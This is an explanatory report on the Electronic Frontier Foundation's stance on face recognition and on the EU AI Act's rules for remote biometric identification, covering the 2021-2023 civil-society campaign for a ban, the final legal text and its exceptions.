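# The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the biometric surveillance rules of the EU AI Act

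## EFF, its view of face recognition, and the terms of the dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US non-profit organisation that works on civil liberties in digital technology. It wants governments to stop using face recognition altogether. It also belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network that campaigned from 2021 to 2023 for a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in the European Union's AI Act. RBI means identifying people at a distance, usually without their participation, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Act instead prohibits police from using live RBI in public places, with exceptions. EFF warned in *A Fundamental-Rights Centered EU Digital Policy* (2024), a set of recommendations to European lawmakers, that these exceptions "risk undermining key safeguards".

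### EFF and its membership of EDRi

EFF was founded in 1990 and calls itself "the leading nonprofit organization defending civil liberties in the digital world". Its methods include lawsuits, policy analysis, grassroots activism and writing software. Nicole Ozer, who came from civil-liberties work in California, became executive director in June 2026. Christoph Schmon, the International Policy Director, represents EFF before lawmakers in Brussels. According to EFF's staff list, he previously ran the consumer rights team at the European Consumer Organisation. EFF's 2024 recommendations name two contacts, Schmon and Svea Windwehr, who was then Assistant Director of EU Policy.

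EFF joined EDRi in 2007, according to *How EFF Works in Europe* (December 2024) by Jillian C. York, EFF's Director for International Freedom of Expression. EDRi has more than 50 member organisations. Under the rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, each member has an equal voice in the network's political positions and a vote at its general assembly. In return, members support EDRi's campaigns "on a best effort basis" and follow strict policies about who may speak for the network. The rules do not make members signatories to EDRi's publications. EFF's membership is therefore decent evidence that it could influence EDRi's positions, but weak evidence that it agreed with any particular sentence in an EDRi letter.

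Paige Collings, a Senior Speech and Privacy Activist at EFF, sits on EDRi's board, but according to EDRi's *Board*, board members act as individuals and do not represent their organisations.

EFF signs some letters in its own name. In August 2026 it joined seven other groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, in asking a British police force to halt its planned roll-out of live face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Two months earlier it had signed a letter with Foxglove, Human Rights Watch and 60 other organisations against software that estimates the age of asylum-seeking children from their faces (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*). Its name is not on the main letters of the AI Act campaign. Readers can easily miss this because two other EDRi members, Electronic Frontier Finland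 and Electronic Frontier Norway, signed some of them.

### How a face search works

EFF published an explainer on face recognition in October 2021. A camera captures an image, and software finds the faces in it (face detection). The software then reduces each face to a set of numbers that summarise its distinguishing features, which EFF calls a faceprint and engineers usually call a template. It compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. The system returns as candidate matches all stored faces that score at or above a threshold someone set beforehand.

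A candidate match therefore means only that the software's similarity score for two faces met the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people police are looking for but also flags more strangers, and raising it does the reverse.

The AI Act's vocabulary depends on what the software compares, and when:

- **Verification** compares one face with one template. A phone that unlocks for its owner works this way, and the owner knows about it and takes part.
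- **Real-time RBI** compares many faces with many templates while people are still in front of the camera. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, includes the example of police cameras in a shopping mall that look for wanted people. An officer may act on an alert within moments, which leaves little opportunity to check it.
- **Post RBI** runs the same kind of search later, on recorded material. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, and an innocent person became the target of a criminal investigation. The country's data protection authority found the police's conduct unlawful after a complaint by a digital-rights group, which told the story in epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.
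- **Biometric categorisation** assigns a person to a group and need not produce a name. An advertising display that picks its adverts by the viewer's apparent age or gender does this, as does software that guesses sexual orientation from photographs.

EFF's explainer takes a broader view and also covers *face tracking*, which follows one person from camera to camera, and *face clustering*, which gathers all the pictures of one person in a collection. Neither requires knowing the person's name. For example, police could follow an unknown protester from a rally to a parked car and then look up the number plate. A rule about comparing faces with a database might not apply to this practice, so EFF wants legislators to cover every form of the technology.

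### A worked example of false alerts

The error rates and crowd sizes below are purely illustrative; they do not describe any real system.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Police load a watchlist of 1,000 faces. The software compares each passer-by with all 1,000, so the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

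or about one in a thousand. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification.) If 100,000 people walk past in a day, the police should expect about 100 false alerts.

If 20 people on the watchlist are in that crowd and the software recognises 18 of them, the police receive roughly 118 alerts, of which 18, or about 15%, are correct. The share is this low, even though the software errs once in a million comparisons, because the crowd is large and few people in it are on the watchlist.

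If face recognition wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone else's phone, because the phone makes only one comparison. At the same error rate, a search of 600,000 faces, the size of the Austrian database, produces 0.6 false matches on average. Even if the person in the photograph is not in the database, the search has about a 45% chance of returning somebody.

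Police can reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold or shortening the watchlist. An officer can also check each match before acting, but such checks sometimes fail. US police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a false match. He spent ten days in jail, although he had been 30 miles from the scene.

Error rates also differ between groups. EFF notes that tests by the US standards agency NIST found higher false-positive rates for faces that were not white and male. If the rate in the example were ten times higher for one group, about one in a hundred innocent members of that group would set off an alert. EFF also cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for a fortyfold gap in error rates between women of colour and white men. That study measured how often commercial software misjudged a person's gender, so it bears more directly on categorisation than on identification.

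### Why EFF wants a ban on government use

EFF set out its general position in *Resisting the Menace of Face Recognition* (October 2021), by Adam Schwartz, who called the technology "so destructive that government must not use it at all".

Schwartz argues that face recognition threatens privacy because people show their faces everywhere and cannot change them. Once a city has enough cameras, an agency can use face recognition to work out cheaply where someone has been and with whom. Stolen face images also create a security problem, because victims cannot replace their faces as they would a password. Thieves stole the images of about 184,000 travellers from a contractor of the US border agency.

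Schwartz argues that people speak and associate less freely when they expect the police to identify them. He names several US agencies that used face recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters, including the Park Police and the police of Miami and Pittsburgh. These cases are good evidence that police use the technology on demonstrators, but he relies on research about surveillance in general to argue that it deters people from protesting.

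Schwartz's argument about race depends only partly on errors. False matches had led to the arrest of at least three Black men by the time he wrote. But he argues that even a perfectly accurate system would harm people of colour most, because authorities put more cameras in their neighbourhoods and have often used surveillance against racial-justice activists. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, made the same point about police use as a whole, arguing that face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

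This is EFF's main disagreement with European lawmakers. Better software and careful supervision could in principle prevent false matches, but in EFF's view these are only part of the problem, and better software also makes it easier to track individuals reliably. A judge's approval can restrict whom the police look for, but the camera still takes a template of everyone who walks past.

The opposing argument is based on proportionality. As the Bundesnetzagentur summarises the Act's reasoning, a strictly necessary use in a narrowly defined situation can outweigh the risk to fundamental rights, for example when searching for an abducted person or preventing an imminent attack. Nottinghamshire Police defended face recognition in 2026 as "just another tool to fight crime". Collings answered that live face recognition treats every passer-by as a suspect by default. That is a serious objection,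 but it does not settle how much weight to give a found child or a prevented attack. *Resisting the Menace of Face Recognition* does not estimate what police would lose under a ban, so a reader who accepts the proportionality test will find EFF's case incomplete. EFF does not accept that test for government face recognition, and in 2025 it extended its demand for a ban to governments across Europe.

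### A different rule for private use

EFF does not ask for the same ban on companies and individuals. In January 2021 EFF explained that it wants strict limits on private use, built around consent:

- A company must obtain written opt-in consent before it takes a faceprint, and further consent before it discloses one.
- It must delete the faceprint once it has served its purpose or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.
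- It must store faceprints securely and may never sell them.
- A person whose rights it violates can sue.

EFF would also bar companies from using a faceprint for anything beyond what the person asked for, and from charging more to people who refuse. Its model is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case brought under that law over its photo-tagging feature.

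EFF stops short of supporting a ban on private use, partly for practical reasons. Some people lock their phones with their faces and might not lock them at all otherwise. Researchers and campaigners also need the technology to expose its faults. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and got false matches with arrest photographs, disproportionately for members of colour. A ban on private use would have made that test illegal. EFF's position also rests on a broader suspicion, which it states openly, that governments often serve the powerful when they take a technology away from the public.

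The consent rule would prevent some private uses of face recognition without banning them all. A shop, for example, could not scan everyone at its entrance, because it cannot collect written consent from each person who comes in. When Portland, Oregon, prohibited face recognition both by the city and by private businesses open to the public, EFF supported the first prohibition and declined to support the second. In airports, EFF opposes all government use, including by security contractors, but would let travellers and retailers use the technology under the consent rules. The ban on government use would also stop governments from buying faceprints from a company such as Clearview AI, which built its database from billions of photographs without asking the people in them.

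EFF's more recent work on private use fits this policy, since strangers who walk past someone wearing smart glasses with face recognition have not consented to it. In June 2026, Quintin (2026) reported in *Move Fast, Surveil Things* that EFF's technologists had confirmed that the companion app for Meta's smart glasses contained face recognition code, and called the feature dangerous. In *VICTORY*, published days later, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) celebrated Meta's removal of the code.

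In the European dispute, a demand to ban private operators outright would go further than EFF's stated policy, so such a demand from an allied organisation does not by itself show that EFF supports it.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament and the Council then work on the proposal separately. EU citizens elect the members of Parliament, while the Council consists of ministers from the member states' governments. In Parliament, committees vote on amendments before the full chamber does. In the Council, governments settle on a common position called a general approach. epicenter.works' *round two*, a campaign page about a different EU law, describes the same stages, ending with a final decision on which "both must agree". Negotiators from Parliament and the Council usually work out a common text with the Commission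 in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Parliament and the Council must then formally adopt that text. Campaigners can therefore win a prohibition in Parliament's version of a law and still lose part of it in the trilogue, which they can't take part in.

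## The campaign for a full ban, 2021 to 2023, and EFF's part in it

The campaigners wrote to the institutions as each took up the AI Act, first the Commission, then Parliament and the Council, and finally the trilogue negotiators. EDRi signed all six main letters, dated from January 2021 to December 2023. EFF signed none of them, but it did sign a worldwide statement against face recognition that EDRi helped to coordinate in September 2023, during the trilogue.

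### How the demand grew

On 12 January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal, 62 organisations asked six commissioners to write "red lines" into the coming law. In EDRi's *Open letter* (2021), they called for a ban on the "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted use of biometrics" in public spaces where it could lead to mass surveillance.

"Indiscriminate" could be read as still allowing police to use face recognition to look for a particular suspect, but the signatories also wrote that any biometric surveillance of a public place is indiscriminate by definition, because it processes everyone's data. By that definition, they were already making most of the later letters' demands. They also wanted the ban to bind private companies. They did not yet distinguish live from recorded footage. They asked for limits on software that infers sensitive characteristics, but not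 for a specific ban on biometric categorisation.

On 1 April 2021 a coalition of 52 organisations asked Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, to support a ban on biometric mass surveillance, adding that it should be "without exceptions". The letter, Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), still left room for biometric uses that do not amount to mass surveillance, if strictly necessary and proportionate. The signatories cited a supporting letter from 116 members of the European Parliament and a petition by Reclaim Your Face, the coalition that ran the public campaign. The petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, which needs a million signatures before the Commission must formally respond. It had about 43,500 at the time and just over 70,000 a year later.

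The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The only remote biometric identification (RBI) it would have banned was real-time use by police in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for searching for victims of crime such as missing children, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding people suspected of serious offences. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US group, called the prohibitions "very limited" in *European Commission Proposes Risk-Based AI Regulation, Banning ‘Unacceptable’ Uses* (2021). EDRi objected in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that most biometric mass surveillance would remain legal.

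The Commission had nevertheless made a concession useful to the campaign when it wrote that the technology could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" in a large part of the population, as Reclaim Your Face's *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation* pointed out. After that, the argument was less about whether RBI harms bystanders than about which purposes, if any, could justify the harm.

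Two months later the EU's main data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, sided with the campaign. EPIC (2021) reported that they wanted a ban on AI for "automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces". Their support counts for a lot on privacy, but they are not responsible for finding missing children or preventing attacks.

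EDRi and nine other groups then drafted a much more detailed statement, dated 30 November 2021, which Amnesty International published as *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). More than 110 organisations asked Parliament and the Council to change Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, in these ways:

- Apply the RBI ban to everyone, not only the police.
- Ban post RBI as well as real-time RBI.
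- Delete the exceptions.
- Stop companies from selling RBI systems if they could reasonably foresee a prohibited use.
- Ban biometric categorisation that tracks or judges people in public spaces, or that sorts them by protected characteristics anywhere.

On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations asked members of Parliament to table amendments along these lines. In their letter, published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2022), they also explained what "remote" should mean. Unlocking a phone or using an automatic passport gate would stay legal. The ban would cover cameras placed far enough away to scan several people, possibly without their knowledge, even if a sign warned people about the camera. They noted that Italy had introduced a moratorium on public face recognition and that Germany's governing coalition had called for an EU-wide ban.

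### The Council's and Parliament's answers

The Council moved in the opposite direction. Its general approach of 6 December 2022 let police use real-time RBI in public "when strictly necessary", in the words of Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*. It expanded the permitted purposes to cover threats to critical infrastructure and health, and further offences that carry a sentence of five years or more. It also excluded border areas from the definition of publicly accessible space, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*. Germany and reportedly Austria dissented, according to EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*.

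On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted a position much closer to the campaign's demands, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The table compares the three institutions' texts at the start of the trilogue with those demands.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Campaign, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI by police in public | Ban with exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Full ban | Full ban |
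| Real-time RBI by others in public | No ban | No ban | Full ban | Full ban |
| Post RBI in public | No ban | No ban | Ban, except for police investigating a serious crime with a judge's approval | Full ban |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | No ban | Ban for listed sensitive characteristics | Ban for sensitive characteristics, and for any categorisation in public spaces |

The campaign therefore won a full ban on live use in Parliament's text, but not on later searches. Amnesty International (2023) welcomed the vote but warned that it left migrants and refugees at risk. In July 2023, 150 signatories restated in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* the whole demand for a ban on real-time and post RBI "by all actors, without exception". On 19 September, another coalition repeated the demand in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023) and specified that the ban should cover border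 areas and areas around migration detention facilities.

By the end of the year the campaigners were defending what Parliament had voted for. On 8 December 2023, as the last negotiation dragged on, they used EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) to urge lawmakers to reject the governments' demands on police AI. They cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the EU data protection authorities in support of Parliament's position, but did not repeat the call for a ban covering all actors without exception. The deal reached that day fell well short of such a ban.

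### Had existing law failed?

The EU already restricted the use of biometric data before the AI Act, so campaigners had to explain why the EU needed another ban. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exemption applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A separate directive lets police process such data only when strictly necessary and authorised by EU or national law.

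In the April 2021 letter, the signatories argued that neither restriction worked in practice. Public bodies and companies claimed consent without a proper basis, and police forces applied the necessity test badly. Campaigners then had to pursue each deployment through investigations, complaints and lawsuits. The signatories cited Como, Italy, where campaigners successfully challenged the legality of a face recognition system and the city shut it down, but Turin then introduced the same use. They also cited a Danish law that led to biometric surveillance of people attending football matches.

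The Como case is weaker evidence than it looks. Existing law stopped the system there but did not deter the next city, and a new ban would also need authorities willing to enforce it. A clear prohibition would make enforcement easier, though, because a complainant would have to prove only that a city was using the system, not that the use was disproportionate.

The Danish example supports the campaign better. When a national parliament has authorised the surveillance, it is much harder to win a complaint that the surveillance lacks a legal basis. An EU-wide ban without exceptions would prevent national parliaments from authorising it.

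### Are later searches as harmful as live ones?

The November 2021 signatories wrote that post RBI can be "equally harmful". The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office called the distinction between live and later use "arbitrary", according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

This is right about anonymity. A demonstrator gains little from a ban on live face recognition if police can search the recordings a week later. Recordings also give police the extra power to choose a target after the event and trace that person's movements through old footage.

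The comparison is less convincing for mistaken identity. An investigator with a recording has time to check the match and ask a judge for permission, while an officer with a live alert often does not, so Parliament's exception for post RBI makes sense here. But the Austrian protest case showed that investigators who have time to check a match may not do so carefully.

### The dispute over exceptions

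The governments justify exceptions by pointing to victims, terrorism and serious crime. If police had a photograph of a kidnapped child and there were cameras in the railway station, a ban without exceptions would stop them from using face recognition to look for the child, even if a judge approved the search. This case is difficult for the campaign because the danger is grave and the police know whom they are looking for. The Council's longer list of purposes is harder to defend, because many offences can carry a five-year sentence without anybody's life being in danger.

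Ella Jakubowska, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi, complained that governments were relying on "vague claims of 'safety' and 'security'" and had produced no objective evidence. Big Brother Watch's *180+ tech experts call for global stop to facial recognition surveillance* (2023), which included her comments, also reported that more than 89% of UK police face recognition alerts up to that point had pointed to the wrong person. This figure is strong evidence of how many bystanders such systems flag, but it doesn't show how many victims or attackers police would fail to find without them.

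The campaigners did not measure that drawback either. In June 2021 EDRi co-drafted a letter for a worldwide audience, Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). Its signatories wrote, without giving figures, that violations of rights would always "vastly" outweigh any benefits and that police already had sufficient resources to keep people safe. Under EU law, a government that limits a fundamental right has to show that the limit is necessary and proportionate, so a lack of evidence counts against broad exceptions, though it does not prove that a search for a kidnapped child could never be proportionate.

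The campaign's better argument is that even a narrow exception, such as searching for one child at short notice, requires police to have cameras, software and a database already in place. The June 2021 signatories warned that the existence of such tools encourages "function creep", in which authorities gradually find new purposes for them. The drafting of the AI Act lends this some support, because governments lengthened the list of permitted purposes between April 2021 and December 2022, before the Act became law.

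The May 2022 signatories also argued against exceptions because the proposal "practically provides a legal basis" for surveillance that data protection law should already prohibit. The reasoning was that police may process biometric data only if a law authorises it, and many forces had no such law for live face recognition. If the AI Act listed purposes for which police may use the technology, a government could point to the list as proof that the EU considers those uses acceptable.

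This overstates the direct legal effect. Under the Commission's proposal, each member state still had to decide whether to allow the exceptions and write its own detailed rules. EDRi's later description of the Council's text as a possible "first step towards a legal basis" is more accurate. The political effect could still be considerable, because a minister who wants a national law allowing the exceptions can more easily propose one once the EU has drafted the conditions.

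### What EFF signed

EFF is also missing from several other letters of the period. Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* lists the organisations that had signed the June 2021 global letter by December of that year, and EFF is not among them. Privacy International's *Joint statement*, the December 2022 letter on migration, called for a ban on RBI at borders. EFF did not sign it or the police letter of September 2023. Electronic Frontier Finland and Electronic Frontier Norway signed all three letters. EFF was also not among the 12 signatories of a shorter letter sent to Parliament's lead negotiators in October 2023, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong on AI Act* (2023).

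EDRi's signature in January 2021 does not count as EFF's, because EDRi signed together with 14 members that it listed by name, and EFF was not among them. The drafting credits on the November 2021 and July 2023 statements do not include EFF either, although Electronic Frontier Norway helped draft the second.

EFF signed Statewatch's *Global statement* (2023) of 26 September 2023, which EDRi and Big Brother Watch coordinated. The copy from epicenter.works, also titled *Global statement*, lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Electronic Frontier Finland separately, which rules out a confusion of the two names. About 120 organisations and 60 individuals called on "police, other state authorities and private companies" to immediately stop using face recognition for surveillance of publicly accessible spaces and of people in migration or asylum contexts.

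The statement does not mention the AI Act or ask for any law, but other signatories linked it to EU legislation. Jakubowska used the launch to urge the EU to adopt strong bans, and Human Rights Watch's *Time to Ban Facial Recognition from Public Spaces and Borders* (2023) welcomed the latest draft of the Act for its "increased commitment" to a ban. Signatories did not have to share the same reasons; the statement mentions concerns ranging from incompatibility with human rights to missing safeguards and a lack of evidence. EFF's signature therefore shows that it wanted this surveillance to stop everywhere, including in the EU, while negotiators were deciding how much of it to allow, but it does not show that EFF backed a particular amendment.

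EFF seems to have published little or nothing of its own about the Act's biometric rules while lawmakers were negotiating them. The earliest comment that is easy to find is an email from Christoph Schmon, which Gizmodo's *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild* (2023) quoted after the December deal. EFF may have said more in meetings with lawmakers or within EDRi, but its documented part in the campaign is its membership of EDRi and its signature on the global statement.

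### "All actors" and EFF's policy on private use

The campaign demanded a ban that applied to "all actors", which goes further than EFF's rule that private use requires consent. EFF defends that rule as a balance between people's right "to use and develop" technology and their right to be free from other people's use of it. The campaigners were more worried than EFF about how private operators might use the technology. The June 2021 signatories described companies that compile watchlists of "suspicious" people and share them among clients, so that untrained staff in one shop can cause problems for a person in many others.

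In most practical cases the two policies lead to the same result. Both would stop a shopping centre from scanning everyone at its entrance, and both would let a phone recognise its owner. They differ when a private operator scans a group in a publicly accessible place and everyone in it has actually agreed. EFF's rule would permit that, while a ban on all RBI in such places would not.

EFF and the European campaigners also differ on how far to trust consent. The campaigners wanted a prohibition partly because they believed companies were already misusing consent under the GDPR. EFF would rather make consent stricter. Whether this would work in Europe depends heavily on people's right to sue, since the GDPR's consent rules were already demanding on paper.

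EFF's policy on government use is broader than the campaign's. The campaign concentrated on remote identification in publicly accessible spaces and explicitly accepted passport gates, while EFF opposes government face recognition in airports altogether.

The September 2023 statement fits EFF's policy on private use better than the June 2021 letter does, because its signatories asked companies to stop rather than asking lawmakers to make them stop. This difference does not explain EFF's whole record, however. EFF did not sign the letter of 8 December 2023 either, and that letter was mainly about police, migration and national security, where EFF had no policy of tolerating face recognition.

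## The December 2023 deal and EFF's criticism of the final text

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks. Parliament gave up the full ban on real-time RBI that it had adopted in June and accepted a ban on police use with three exceptions. It also gave up its ban on post RBI, which the Act allows as a high-risk use. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May.

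### When police may use live face recognition

The final text, which the Council of the European Union published in 2024, prohibits real-time RBI for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack
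- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned

Annex II's 16 entries include terrorism, murder and rape, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence, so a suspect who would probably get a few months can still qualify. The governments had also wanted to use live RBI against threats to critical infrastructure. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, such a threat qualifies only if disrupting the infrastructure would put lives or physical safety in imminent danger, for example by cutting off basic supplies.

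Police who have one of these purposes must still meet several conditions:

1. Their country must have passed a law that allows live RBI and specifies for which purposes and offences. It may allow fewer than the Act does, or none.
2. The police force must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, after checking that it is necessary, proportionate and no wider than it has to be in time, area and the people it targets.
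4. The police must notify two supervisors of each use: the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

In an urgent case, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. According to the recitals, a case is urgent only if getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and the results, though this does not undo any arrest already made. The Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision, so a search could run for longer than 24 hours before anyone outside the police has reviewed it.

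The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act. It covers only the use of real-time RBI, while most other prohibitions in Article 5 also cover sale. Companies may therefore sell these systems and police may install them, so the ban largely fails to address campaigners' worry about function creep. The ban does not bind Denmark's police and binds Ireland's only in part, because both countries have opt-outs from EU justice policy. Campaigners had cited a Danish surveillance law in 2021 as a reason for an EU-wide ban.

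The ban also does not apply at border controls, although a coalition including Amnesty International had asked for this in September 2023. Elsewhere, it can be unclear which spaces count as "publicly accessible". Seventeen members of Parliament (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) asked the Commission to explain how the term applies to places such as the surroundings of schools.

The ban doesn't cover private operators unless they act for the police. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for campaigners by Ella Jakubowska, argues that the Act nevertheless treats all RBI by shops, companies and other public bodies as already illegal under the GDPR. This goes further than the recital it is based on, which records that national data protection authorities have already prohibited such uses but that the GDPR allows limited exceptions.

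### Searching recordings

The Act classifies all RBI that is not real-time as post RBI. The real-time category includes systems with short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Act does not specify how long a delay must be before the lighter rules for post RBI apply.

Lawmakers treated live use as worse partly because it leaves little opportunity to check a match, which is less of a problem with recordings. According to the recitals, post RBI is also intrusive, but the governments had never agreed to ban it. As a compromise, lawmakers classified it as high-risk and added a special rule for police.

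The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police who use post RBI to search for a suspect or convicted person to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If they ask afterwards, they do not have to show that the case was urgent. The authorisation can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

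The rules for searching recordings include no list of offences and no minimum sentence. Police may not run untargeted searches "without any link" to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person, but almost any investigation has such a link. They must record each search in the police file and report on their searches once a year.

In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of Parliament, charged that the drafting after the December talks had weakened the deal on post RBI. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) offers some evidence for this. It reported the day after the deal that negotiators had restricted post RBI to suspects of "serious crime", with the threshold still undecided. The final article contains no such restriction. The Council presidency, however, described the January work as bringing the recitals into line with articles already agreed in December,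 in a note of 26 January to the member states' ambassadors (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). EDRi's report shows that people close to the talks expected a limit, but it doesn't prove that a written one disappeared, because EDRi was summarising a political deal before it had seen the drafts.

Police do not yet have to follow the authorisation rule. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the start date is now 2 December 2027, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Until December 2027, police searches of recordings fall under the older directive on police data. EDRi's guide claimed that post RBI would be "de-facto banned" until countries updated their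 laws to meet the Act's conditions. Article 26 does not support this, because it does not require a new national law for post RBI, as the Act does for live RBI.

### One robbery under both sets of rules

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at knifepoint and the shop's camera records his face. Police do not know his name and want to look for him with live cameras at the main railway station.

The knife matters because Annex II covers only "organised or armed robbery". If the man had acted alone and unarmed, police could not use live RBI to find him. In this example, their country has passed a law that includes armed robbery, and the maximum sentence is over four years. If the police complete their assessment, register the system and provide evidence that the man often travels through a particular station, a judge could approve their request to use live RBI there for three days.

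One legal doubt about this search is that the Act lets police use live RBI only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". EDRi, following the law professor Douwe Korff, takes "confirm" to mean that police must already know who the person is, which would rule out the search. But the Act also expressly allows the "identification" of suspects, which would be pointless if police already had to know who they were. Police can therefore probably search for one particular man with only a photograph of him.

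The software then compares each passer-by with a single face. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, 100,000 passers-by a day would set off an average of 0.1 false alerts, compared with about 100 for a watchlist of 1,000 faces. Targeting one person therefore greatly reduces false alerts, but it does not address EFF's other objection, because the system still creates a template of each of the 100,000 faces.

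After three days the police have not found him, and they turn to recordings. This example assumes that the rule on post RBI already applies. The police first compare the picture from the shop with a large database of known faces to get a name. They need no authorisation because this is an initial identification. A search of this kind, however, led Austrian police to investigate an innocent person. The Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. This should prevent an arrest on that evidence alone, but it is less clear that it would prevent police from opening an investigation.

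Once the police have the man's name, they want to trace him through last week's recordings from the station. They need authorisation for this, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting the search. The knife no longer makes a difference, because the same rule would apply if he had stolen a bicycle.

### Sorting people by sensitive traits

The Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Unlike the ban on live RBI, this ban covers sale as well as use and applies to private companies. EDRi points out that the list omits gender, gender identity, health and disability. Systems that infer other sensitive or protected characteristics are legal but classed as high-risk. The Act does not include the campaign's proposed ban on all categorisation in public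 spaces. In its January note, the Council presidency called the result "a very limited prohibition".

The dispute is about the clause at the end of the ban, which exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", such as images, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Suppose police run software on recordings of a demonstration to pick out people who it judges to be Muslim from their appearance. On a wide reading, the last words of the clause exempt anything the police do with biometric data, including this use of the software. On a narrow reading, police may sort a collection of images by visible features but may not infer an individual's religion.

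The narrow reading is more convincing. The relevant recital's example is sorting by hair or eye colour, and it applies the condition of lawful acquisition to categorisation as well as to labelling and filtering. The wide reading would also lift the ban for the authorities whose use of biometric categorisation could do the most harm. But recitals only help to interpret an article, and this article is worded loosely enough for a police force to argue for the wide reading.

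### National security

The Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. If an intelligence service uses live face recognition in a city centre purely for national security, none of the rules above apply, even if it borrows a system that the police bought for ordinary law enforcement. The Act does apply when the police use the same system to look for a robber.

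EDRi called this exclusion a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for governments that invoke national security. Legally, a government has to do more than invoke it, because the word "exclusively" rules out mixed purposes and the recitals place public security within the Act. But national and public security are hard to separate, since a planned terrorist attack threatens both. According to an analysis published by Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, this difficulty would add to legal uncertainty. A regulator would often have to rely on the government's own description of its activities. EDRi also cites an argument by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that the EU treaties do not allow such a blanket exclusion, which a court could still test.

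### EFF's criticism

EFF commented on the final rules in a few lines of its 2024 recommendations to EU lawmakers. It wrote that the provisions on biometric surveillance "leave many questions open" and that police exceptions could undermine the limits on face recognition and predictive policing. It asked for "robust, rights-based enforcement" and added that machine learning is generally unfit for decisions that affect people's rights. Apart from Christoph Schmon's email to Gizmodo in December 2023, this is the earliest EFF criticism of the final rules that is easy to find.

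The passage cites no article of the Act and does not specify which questions are open. Its links lead to EFF's general page on biometrics and a 2020 article on predictive policing. For a detailed case, readers have to turn to EDRi's guide. Its acknowledgements cover the EDRi network as a whole and list contributors from about ten organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, but not EFF. Readers can use the guide to judge whether EFF's charge is plausible, but its arguments are not EFF's.

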